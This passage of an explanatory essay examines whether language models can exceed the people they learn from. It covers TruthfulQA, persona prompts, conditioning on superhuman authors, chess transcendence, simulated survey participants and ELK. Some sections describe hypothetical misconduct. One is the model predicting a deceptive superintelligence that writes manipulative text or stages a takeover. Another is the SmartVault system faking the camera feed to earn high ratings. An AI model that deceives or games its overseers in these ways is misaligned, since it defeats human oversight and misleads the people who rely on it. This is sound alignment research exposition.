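One explanation for the contrast with writing is that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that models may have beaten humans at prediction partly by storing more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

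### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

Better prediction can even make answers worse. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely in the model's training text. The questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people get them wrong because of a false belief.

Other false answers have a different cause. When someone asked GPT-3 for 1,241 × 123, it gave 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it hadn't learned to multiply. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer such mistakes but repeat more superstitions.

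The results in 2021 matched this expectation. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass reflecting light. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain why they were less truthful.

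The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a human. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the human's. The human was one person with internet access and about two minutes per question. This person did much better than the people whose misconceptions the models were repeating, so a model could imitate human writing well and still score far below this person. The researchers had also dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered its score.

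Larger models no longer tend to score lower on TruthfulQA. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), an update by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even base models seem to improve as they grow. Base models still score well below post-trained models of similar general ability, so post-training probably accounts for much of the gain. The paper suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was close to the human level on a new version with two answer choices.

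Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA need some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version has a milder form of this problem. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports a score of 68.9% for a classifier that looks only at features such as length, hedging and negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of 790 and barely changed the models' ranking, so the benchmark still seems useful for comparing them. The 2021 results for full-sentence answers don't have this flaw, because people judged those answers.

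In studies of other misconceptions, models sometimes do better than people and sometimes worse. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 myths, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. The models endorsed between 8% and 24% of the myths, while the rates in the human results used for comparison were 51% and 63%. But in *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), which used 28 statements about autism, models were wrong 44.8% of the time and people 36.2%. About a fifth of those people had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have helped them.

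Koopman and Zuccon also had each model write a passage defending a myth, then asked it the question again with that passage in the prompt. Endorsement of the myths rose to 65% for one Llama model and 51% for Gemini, but fell from 8% to 4% for a newer Llama model. Most of these models could generate arguments for either side, and the text in the prompt strongly affected which side their answers supported.

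## What happens when a prompt asks for a superhuman author

janus passes on a story from a user who had asked a language model a question and got a poor answer. The user then told the model to simulate "a supersmart version of itself", and the first thing it wrote was correct. *janus simulators*, a post on Astral Codex Ten that retells the story, suggests that the model hadn't been trying to answer the question the first time, only to continue the text.

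That may be right, but luck could also explain it. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, then 30% of the users who get a wrong answer and ask again in the same words will get the right one. A user who had changed the prompt before asking again would probably credit the change. janus also warned that a prompt that seems to work may still produce an answer well short of the best the model could give.

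### Experiments with expert personas

Researchers have tested a milder version of this trick, the persona prompt, which tells a model who it is, usually in one line such as "You are an expert in biology". They compare the model's answers with its answers to the same questions without that line.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested expert personas with nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The personas mostly helped a little or made no significant difference. In the best case, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks when it played an expert in the specific field of each question. But when Gemma-2-27B played experts in very narrow fields, it got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on only half as many. On average, scores rose 0.8 percentage points with each step up in the persona's specialization,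 0.7 with each step up in education, and 0.2 with each step toward a closer match between expertise and subject. On most tasks, an expert in the wrong subject did about as well as an expert in the right one.

Irrelevant details often mattered more. When the researchers told the models things like "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst cases. They scored each model on the most damaging of twelve names or six colours, which makes large drops easier to find, but a person's favourite colour wouldn't affect their algebra.

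Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six models with twelve personas in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, and found that personas lowered accuracy on factual questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. They also asked Mistral-7B for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, although there is only one.

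Personas did improve the format and tone of answers in that study, and a safety-monitor persona raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. But in models with extra training on worked reasoning, almost any persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, whatever the persona's field. The extra text therefore probably helped more than the expertise it described.

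With open-ended questions, an expert persona can make an answer look better without making it more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 such questions and had another model grade the answers out of five. Accuracy was 4.054 with no role and 4.052 with a general expert role. Depth of expertise rose from 3.638 to 3.823, while clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.716. Matching the role more closely to the question increased depth further but reduced clarity and, slightly, accuracy. The accuracy scores are one model's impressions, so they are weaker evidence than the multiple-choice scores.

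The results also vary by model. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten personas on cultural knowledge. Every persona improved Llama 3.1 8B's score, by between 8.1 and 12.8 points, and "Professor" improved it the most. Another model lost five or six points with every persona. For frontier models, the choice of persona changed scores by at most 0.8 points. *mimeo* (2026), a paper on turning experts' public writing into instructions for AI agents, summarises an earlier study of 162 personas in which adding a persona didn't reliably improve accuracy.

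These findings are compatible with the user's story, because the user's model dated from 2022 or earlier, when bare questions often got poor answers. The later experiments mostly used post-trained assistants, which are already tuned to answer correctly, so an expert persona helps less. A persona also can't supply a fact the model never learned. *mimeo* points out that most of these studies used little more than a name and a role, and that longer prompts built from an expert's work might do better. None of the studies asked for an author more capable than any human.

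### Inferring the author from the prompt

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat conditioning as a kind of inference, much like Shah's rule of thumb about guessing which process produced a text. The model also infers the wider situation, including things the prompt leaves out. If, according to the prompt, someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model should infer that the treasure is already there today.

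The model's inferences depend on what it has learned. Given a prompt in which Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he has gone home to his family, while one that has learned he grew up there might infer that there has been an earthquake.

The user controls only the text of the prompt and has to hope the model infers the intended situation from it. Hubinger and colleagues gave a post-trained version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The model began by writing that there is no single solution, which is probably how most articles with that title would begin. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. They had made the model predict an article presented as a solution, but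 they couldn't tell whether the article was the model's best attempt at solving the problem.

Giving the prompt a future date is no more reliable. When the researchers asked a GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The effect was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treats text about the future as fiction, as in the example of the Alzheimer's cure dated 2041.

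### Alice and the 47 open problems

*Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 post, tries to describe a superhuman author so precisely that the model can't mistake her for anyone else. The prompt introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher and begins an interview with her. Even if her answers are good, the model could be depicting any of these people:

- Aligned Alice, who is as able and helpful as she claims
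- Deceptive Alice, who is able but is only pretending to help
- Confused Alice, an overconfident human who has happened to do well so far

The post first tries to make Confused Alice less likely by adding 132 theorems to the prompt, with Alice's proofs. Someone who can prove that many theorems must be good at mathematics, so she is less likely to be wrong about her talent for research. But if people wrote the proofs, they show only that Alice is as good as those people.

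The next version of the prompt therefore says that Alice has solved 47 open problems. It also says that she wrote her solutions as machine-checkable proofs, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers confirmed them. The user doesn't need to know any of the solutions to specify this ability, which no human has. The checks are meant to rule out an Alice who only believes she has solved the problems.

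The first prompt contains real proofs, while the second only describes some, much as a novelist can describe a genius. The post avoids this difficulty by assuming a model that treats the listed observations as true and predicts well no matter what they are. An ordinary language model receives the list as more text, and its predictions have to account for the chance that someone made it up.

### How much a claim of verification is worth

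Suppose a model has learned from 10,000 texts that claim a great breakthrough. Of these, 9,900 are fiction or boasts, 99 are by experts who made a mistake, and one is by someone who solved the problem. If a prompt contains only a claim of a breakthrough, that claim has a 0.01% chance of being true.

The prompt could also include a sentence saying that independent experts have verified the result. The real solver's text includes such a sentence, but so do 5% of the false ones, because novelists and cranks know that it sounds convincing. That leaves about 500 false texts and one real one, so the chance that the text is genuine rises twentyfold, to about 0.2%.

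Real proofs of known theorems have a different effect. Suppose the real solver could supply them, as could half of the mistaken experts and one in a thousand of the boasters and novelists.

| What the prompt contains | Fiction and boasts | Mistaken experts | Real solver | Chance it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimed breakthrough | 9,900 | 99 | 1 | 0.01% |
| The claim, and a claim of verification | 495 | 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
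| The claim, and real proofs of known theorems | 10 | 50 | 1 | 1.6% |

With these invented numbers, the proofs help more than the claim of verification, and they halve the number of mistaken experts for each real solver. But they remove a much larger share of the boasters, so the most likely author is now Confused Alice, a competent mathematician who is wrong about the breakthrough.

More claims of the same kind add little. An author who invents three proof checkers can also invent seven researchers, so many of the 500 false texts would contain the longer list too. For the text to have an even chance of being genuine, only one of the 9,999 false texts could contain the claim.

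Putting a claim in the prompt that someone checked the work doesn't get it checked, but a user can check what the model writes. *Conditioning Generative Models* suggests asking Alice for some of her proofs and running them through a trusted proof checker. A proof of an open problem that passes is useful regardless of which author the model inferred, but the model still has to find one.

Hubinger and colleagues hope to make prompts more believable by adding observations that are harder to fake. For instance, developers could label every training document with its true date and web address. A user could then put a respected journal's address in the prompt, and the model should be less likely to predict fiction. This would help only if the model had learned to rely on the labels, so the researchers recommend never using false ones in training.

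The table leaves out the possibility that a person typed in a very unlikely prompt to get a better answer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model might infer this and continue with what that person would type next, giving the user a longer prompt instead of a solution. They expect developers to fix this problem anyway, because a model that only extends people's prompts isn't very useful.

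### When the likeliest author is an AI

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from a top human player, but by 2022 it most likely came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to argue that as AI systems improve, a prompt that asks for superhuman work will increasingly make a model predict what an AI would write.

Hubinger and colleagues consider it dangerous to prompt for a superhuman author because the predicted AI might be malign. Suppose a prompt says that a full solution to alignment appeared within a year. People are unlikely to find one so quickly, so the model may predict that a deceptive superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) wrote the text to manipulate its readers. The model would then produce its best imitation of that manipulative text. It wouldn't need to be superintelligent or to have seen a malign superintelligence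 in training, as long as it had learned that one could exist. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who is doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, and whose advice nobody should trust.

How serious this is depends on the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose it assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malign superintelligence already exists in secret, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that people will solve alignment within a year. If the AI would be certain to fake a solution, a page reporting one is 100 times more likely to be written by the AI than by people. If the AI would do so only once in a thousand cases, the page is ten times more likely to be written by people. Nobody knows what probabilities a real model would assign, or whether its predictions would follow this arithmetic.

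A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* had raised a similar worry about prompts about strange worlds. If a prompt describes a world where humanity has banned simulations but still studies alignment, the most likely explanation might be that an AI has taken over and is staging the scene. Another participant asked why that would be more likely than people doing something odd. The question seems fair, since many strange events in history had other explanations.

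Hubinger and colleagues go through several remedies, and find a drawback in each:

- **Describe a world with fewer AIs.** The prompt could mention a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories, or even a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survived. But no such event rules out an AI that already existed and could fake the evidence. Training only on old text would lower that risk, at the cost of a lot of useful data.
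- **Describe a world with safer AIs.** The prompt could say that every major laboratory uses a reliable alignment method. The user would need some idea of what that method is, and could perhaps just use it directly.
- **Remove AI-written text from the training data.** The model might then learn never to predict an AI author. Some AI text would probably get through, however, and a superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wanted.
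- **Split the work into short pieces.** People are more likely to make a small advance in a month than a huge one. But if each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting a malign AI, a user should expect about one such run in every thousand. Feeding the results of one run into the next also makes the whole story less plausible.
- **Accept only machine-checkable proofs.** Few useful answers take this form, and a harmful one might still get past the checker or influence the people who read it.

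They also suggest asking the model how best to prompt it. Progress on that question is more believable than a complete solution to alignment, so the prompt gives the model less evidence of an AI author. The user still has to decide whether to trust the answer.

### How far above human ability this could reach

Even with all these precautions, Hubinger and colleagues don't expect conditioning to work safely for tasks beyond what any conceivable human or group of humans could do. That limit still allows work well beyond any individual's ability, such as the results of a large research institute that has spent decades on one problem. If a prompt asks for more than any human society could produce, the only plausible author is an AI.

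They therefore advise against asking for more than the model can deliver. A user could write a series of prompts, each describing a more impressive and less likely author, measure the quality of the work at each step, and stop when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a grander description only makes an AI author more likely. On this view, asking for a full solution to alignment from a model that can't produce one adds risk without any benefit.

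The argument is about models that really are predictors. Hubinger and colleagues thought some post-trained models might also be predictors, but they were unsure about those trained on human ratings.

### A description far from the training text

All of this assumes that the model responds sensibly to the description of a superhuman author, which its training doesn't guarantee. A low loss shows that a model predicts well on text like its training text. Many different rules could fit that text equally well but give different predictions when a prompt describes a "superhuman researcher".

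Suppose a model's training text includes thousands of student essays marked out of 100, none above 95, and a user asks for an essay that scored 140. A person would probably ignore the odd number and write the best essay they could. The model might do the same. It might instead exaggerate whatever separated the 95s from the 60s, such as longer sentences and more references, and produce an essay that examiners would fail. Or it might treat 140 as a typo and write an average essay.

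In Xiao and colleagues' persona experiments, giving the model an expert role made its answers longer and added specialist terms, but did not make them more accurate. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy mostly rose with the persona's level of education, but graduate-level personas did not fit this pattern. If the trend is unreliable for people with postgraduate degrees, who wrote much of the training text, there is little reason to trust it for superhuman authors, who have never existed.

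On the other hand, janus points out that most prompts that produce coherent text never appeared in training. Models learn to combine familiar parts in new ways, so a model might write a good medieval plumber without having read about one. This argument is persuasive for characters whose parts are all familiar. A superhuman researcher is harder to write, because the training data contains many researchers and plenty of praise for genius, but no examples of superhuman research.

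*Conditioning Generative Models* also expresses doubts on this point, and concedes that most of the exciting uses become much less plausible if the model doesn't handle arbitrary prompts. A sceptical commenter questioned whether a realistic model would simulate such worlds at all. The AI system AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

Users can test whether asking a model for a superhuman author helps on problems whose answers they can check. For superhuman work that nobody can check, they would have to assume that the same prompt still helps.

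## Experiments in which models trained on people match, miss or exceed them

A model can outperform the people it learned from even when its prompt doesn't describe a genius. Suppose a large group of chess players face the same position. Each has a 40% chance of choosing the right move and a 10% chance of choosing each of six wrong ones. A model that learns these probabilities from their games and samples from them will also play the right move 40% of the time. If it always plays the most common move instead, it will be right every time.

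Picking the most common move amounts to taking a vote among the players. This works here because no single mistake is as common as the right move, but it would fail if too many players made the same mistake. If half of them always captured a pawn that is really a trap, while the others played as before, a model that picks the most common move would always capture the pawn. The right move would make up only 20% of all choices and the capture 55%, with 50% from the players who always capture and 5% from the rest.

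A setting called temperature moves a program between copying and voting. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were, while a temperature close to 0 gives almost everything to the commonest move. The chance of the right move in the two groups is then:

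| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Half the players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

In this example, the capture becomes the most common move once about 23% of the players, well under half, fall for the trap and always make it. Voting could likewise make a model repeat the superstition about broken mirrors more reliably, because many people share it.

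### Chess models that outplay their training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small models on games from the chess site Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the written moves and the results, but not the rules or the players' strength. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels.

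The 1000 and 1300 models surpassed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, both reaching a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The 1500 model didn't surpass its players.

The researchers also proved that a model that only copies its players can't beat the best of them, provided every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives the average of the players' results, and an average can't exceed its highest value. If three players choose well 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, a model that copies them chooses well 40% of the time.

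Voting helped most in a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they lose the game with one blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, a vote removes most of the blunders.

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because stronger players' choices vary less. On this view, random mistakes roughly explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the difference between 1500 and 2000. The mistakes that remain at 1500 are presumably more like the trap, which many players misjudge in the same way. The researchers found less variety in the stronger players' moves, but they could measure it only in positions that occur in many games, which leaves out most of the middle game.

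At a low temperature, each move the model plays is roughly the one a reader would most expect from the players it was trained on. But a reader would also expect any of those players to blunder at some point in the game, and the model doesn't. A system can therefore follow human expectations at each step and still outperform the humans.

The gain in ability was modest. Even at the lowest temperature, the 1000 model picked Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

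### Learning from specialists

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the chess effect "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform everyone it imitates. They tested all three by training models on text about a made-up world, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts got over 80% of the facts right at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the true answer and the other 80 are spread over many false ones, so the true answer can still be the most common.

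Skill selection can work even when most people share a mistake, as long as people write more about what they know. Suppose nine people share a misconception about contract law and mention it once each, while a lawyer writes about the same point twenty times. The lawyer's view is then the most common one in the text. In the experiment, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were many experts who mostly wrote about their own subjects.

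When a model learns from specialists, it can beat the best of them just by copying, because the proof about chess players no longer applies. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test split equally between the two subjects. If each expert wrote 90% of the text about their own subject and the other expert wrote the rest, a model that copies at a temperature of 1 will score 84% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%). This is presumably a large part of why a chatbot can discuss more subjects competently than any one person can.

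In skill generalization, nobody in the training data knows the answer. One expert might know who composed an opera and another where that composer was born, so neither can name the birthplace of the opera's composer. A model that had learned both kinds of fact answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for shortcuts such as guessing a name that often appears with that kind of question. The model got over 60% when it could first write down the intermediate name, which splits the question into two that some expert could answer.

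Generalization comes closest of the three to producing new knowledge, and it was the hardest for the models. The answers go beyond what any single expert would have expected to read, but still follow from facts the experts supplied. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills and their artificial setting is much simpler than real text.

### Simulated participants in classic experiments

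Researchers who use models as stand-ins for study participants want the same answers people would give, including the mistakes. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) reran four classic experiments with GPT models. They simulated different participants by changing the name in the prompt, such as Ms. Huang or Mr. Wagner, and had the model complete a record of what that person did.

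In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject unfair ones. The largest model tested closely matched this pattern, rarely accepting offers of $1 or less and almost always accepting $5 or more. Smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer.

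Acceptance rates also varied with the players' names. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. Studies of real people have repeatedly found gender differences in this game, but their findings don't always agree. The model may therefore have reproduced how people expect men and women to behave more than how they actually behave.

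The models also reproduced people's trouble with garden path sentences, which are grammatical but easy to misread, such as "The old man the boat." In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, where an experimenter orders participants to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks, 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end. In Milgram's original, 26 of 40 (65%) did, and with samples this small, the difference could easily be chance. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of these studies, so the researchers also wrote new sentences and a new obedience scenario.

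These results suggest that a model can predict how a typical person will act in a familiar kind of situation, but making such predictions doesn't require it to do anything that people find difficult.

### When simulated people know too much

In the fourth experiment, the simulated participants estimated quantities such as the number of bones in an adult's body. Real people's estimates vary widely, but the median is often close to the truth. In 1907, Francis Galton reported 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median was only 9 pounds off, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

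The scatter disappeared with the newer models, and most simulated participants gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 °C. With text-davinci-003, a forerunner of ChatGPT, most were exactly right on all ten questions. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion. These answers show that the model has the knowledge, but they make it a poor simulator of people, because nobody expects most people to know the melting point of aluminium.

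Voting at a low temperature would also have removed the scatter, for the same reason it improved the chess. But the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, so the scatter was already missing from the models' own predictions. Earlier GPT models didn't show the distortion. The researchers suspect that training for truthfulness caused it, but they didn't test this separately.

They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which Alice, who is five, thinks about travelling to the moon. Alice has overheard that it is 238,900 miles away. Using her fingers and toes, she works out that the journey would take 3,982 hours at 60 miles an hour, or 166 days. The arithmetic is right, but few readers would expect it from a five-year-old. A pure predictor should be able to depict a child who is bad at arithmetic, but GPT-4's later training may have moved it away from pure prediction.

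Newer models also outperform the people they are asked to imitate. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on questions about short texts. The prompt asked each model to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who might not always be right. Pupils in the half of the classes used as the main comparison averaged 68.7%, while the models' averages ranged from 95.6% to 98.5%.

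The models also failed to reproduce the differences between pupils. The researchers measured how far each set of scores was from the pupils' scores, with 0 meaning identical distributions. The distance was 0.006 for a second group of real pupils, 0.518 for random guessing and between 0.634 and 0.773 for the models. Random guessing has a much lower average score (37.8%), but its scores vary. It is still a poor simulation of a pupil, because its mistakes have nothing to do with the text.

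More capable models matched the pupils less closely. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, was further from them than the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by limiting the information a model could use than by telling it to pretend it had less. The model first had to extract a small number of statements from the text, then answer from those alone. This imitates a young reader's limited working memory, and it narrowed the gap between several models and the pupils.

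Simulated adults have the same fault. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, models given only a person's demographic details almost always answered a compound-interest question correctly. When given some of the person's real survey answers, they made a few ordinary errors, such as using simple interest, but were still too accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models meant to imitate particular people had near-perfect knowledge. The models also usually made more rational choices than the people did, but in one case they showed a well-known psychological effect more often than people, probably because their training data included descriptions of it.

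Too little variety among simulated people can cause problems even when their average looks right. Test designers want to use simulated candidates to find out how hard a new question is. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that if nearly every simulated candidate gets the easy questions right, the designers can't tell which of those questions is easiest. The models can still partly rank questions by difficulty, so they have learned something about what people find hard.

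### How SimBench scores a simulation

*SimBench* (ICLR 2026) compares a model's prediction with the whole spread of people's answers. Its 20 datasets cover moral and economic choices, opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, factual questions and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. The researchers tested 45 models.

The score depends on the total variation distance between the predicted and actual percentages, which is half the sum of the differences between them. Suppose 60% of people choose A, 20% choose B, and 10% each choose C and D. A prediction of 25% for every option is 35 points away (half of 35 + 5 + 15 + 15). A model that predicts 40%, 30%, 15% and 15% is 20 points away, so it scores 100 × (1 − 20/35), or about 43. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split scores 0. For the published scores, the researchers divide by the even prediction's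 average distance across the dataset, because using each question's own distance would require dividing by zero when people split evenly.

A model that puts 100% on A correctly identifies the most common answer, but it is 40 points away from the distribution of people's answers and scores −14. The benchmark is therefore a good test for hyper-accuracy because it penalizes a model whose simulated people all give the same answer.

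Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, closing about two fifths of the gap between an even spread of answers and the real ones. Ten models scored below zero. The leading models did well on opinion surveys, but often scored below zero on jokes and on a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes. They also did worse at predicting a particular group's answers, especially when the group was defined by how religious its members were. Larger models generally scored higher, while extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the predictions too rational.

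Scores on *SimBench* had a correlation of 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Both figures come from just eight models. The 95% confidence interval for the MMLU-Pro correlation is about 0.7 to 0.99, which overlaps with the interval for mathematics.

The Norwegian results, where more capable models were worse at simulating pupils, may not conflict with this because the tasks differed. *SimBench* asked post-trained models what percentage of people would choose each option, while Balog and Bakken asked them to answer as one pupil. A teacher may know that a third of the class will get a question wrong and still find it hard to make a pupil's mistakes convincingly. On *SimBench*'s own set of factual questions, taken from wisdom-of-crowds research, the five leading models all scored above 50. Knowledge therefore seems to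 help a model forecast people's answers, but it can make it harder for the model to answer as one of those people.

### What post-training does to the spread of answers

*SimBench* also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Where people mostly agreed, post-training raised scores by as much as 40 points. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and the base models did better on the questions that divided people most. The correlation between disagreement and benefit was −0.942 across groups of questions, but averaging within groups usually makes a correlation look stronger.

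This is probably because post-training rewards a model for finding one good answer, but predicting people's responses requires covering all the answers they give. In a statistical analysis of the effect, post-training directly added about 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted about 1.7 points by making their predictions less varied.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that many reported failures of simulated people come from telling an assistant to play a part. Kang instead uses base models, because they learned from the writing of a huge number of different people. A base model first writes a life story in answer to a request such as "Tell me about yourself", and then answers survey questions as the person in the story. Its answers matched those in surveys by the Pew Research Center more closely than answers produced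 with other ways of describing a person to a model.

The best base model on *SimBench* scored only 15.90. This doesn't refute Kang, because *SimBench* gave base models no life story and read their answers from the probabilities of the option letters, while post-trained models could state their percentages in words. The results do suggest that a base model needs more than a question and a list of options to simulate people well.

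### Human answers without human thinking

A model may also reproduce people's answers through a different process. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared their results with existing human results. The models often showed the same effects as people but made different errors.

In one test, participants say whether each letter in a series matches the one two places earlier. Both people and models are more likely to answer yes wrongly when a letter matches one at a different distance. But the models also answered yes to 33% of the other non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. In the Stroop test, participants name a colour while ignoring a word that names a different one. The conflict lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93%, and the models' from 93% to 56%.

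On other tests, the models were better than people at one version and worse at another. They repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but reversed three digits correctly 61% of the time, against 96% for people. The digits stayed in the models' input, so the task didn't test their memory. The text format may also explain some of the other differences. Larger models generally scored higher, but their scores weren't consistently closer to people's.

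Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments to predict people's choices. One of these experiments is a game with two choices in a row, in which some people plan ahead while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur reproduces the human mix of these two strategies, even though it has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead.

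Critics argue that Centaur therefore doesn't explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not it came from people. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues more generally that a match between a model's answers and people's doesn't show that the same process produced both.

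Centaur can still be a human simulator, but a model that matches people through a different process from theirs may stop matching them when the situation changes. Centaur scored 8.54 on *SimBench*, most of which is unlike the experiments it was trained on. An ordinary post-trained version of the same Llama model scored 16.56, although Centaur kept more of the variety in people's answers.

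## What a human would believe against what is true: the reporter problem

Like Centaur, a system trained to tell the truth could fail in unfamiliar situations. Its answers might be correct throughout training only because they match what a careful human would believe, and they would be wrong whenever something fooled that human. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of avoiding this "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but doesn't state in its output.

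### The SmartVault

The diamond in their report sits in the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

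The search may find a sequence of actions that replaces the diamond with a fake or puts a picture of it in front of the camera. In either case, the video would look fine and get a high rating. People could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

The predictor, however, must have some information about the trick. If it predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because someone has put up a picture, its internal calculations must reflect the picture. The reporter added to the model can use these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter correctly answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

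To train the reporter, people need scenes for which they know the answers. They could have a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and label what happened. They would then have to hope that the reporter still answers correctly when a stronger AI does things people can't understand.

### Two reporters

To show how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows between them. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference means fixing the variables you have observed and working out the probabilities of the others.

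Suppose a guard's Bayes net has three variables: whether someone stole the diamond, whether someone faked the video, and whether the video shows a diamond. The guard thinks that thieves succeed on 1 night in 100 and that 1 in 1,000 of them fakes the video. In a million nights, that makes 10,000 thefts, 10 of them with a faked video. The video would show a diamond on those 10 nights and on the 990,000 nights without a theft. A guard who sees a diamond should therefore put the chance of a theft at 10 in 990,010, or about 1 in 99,000.

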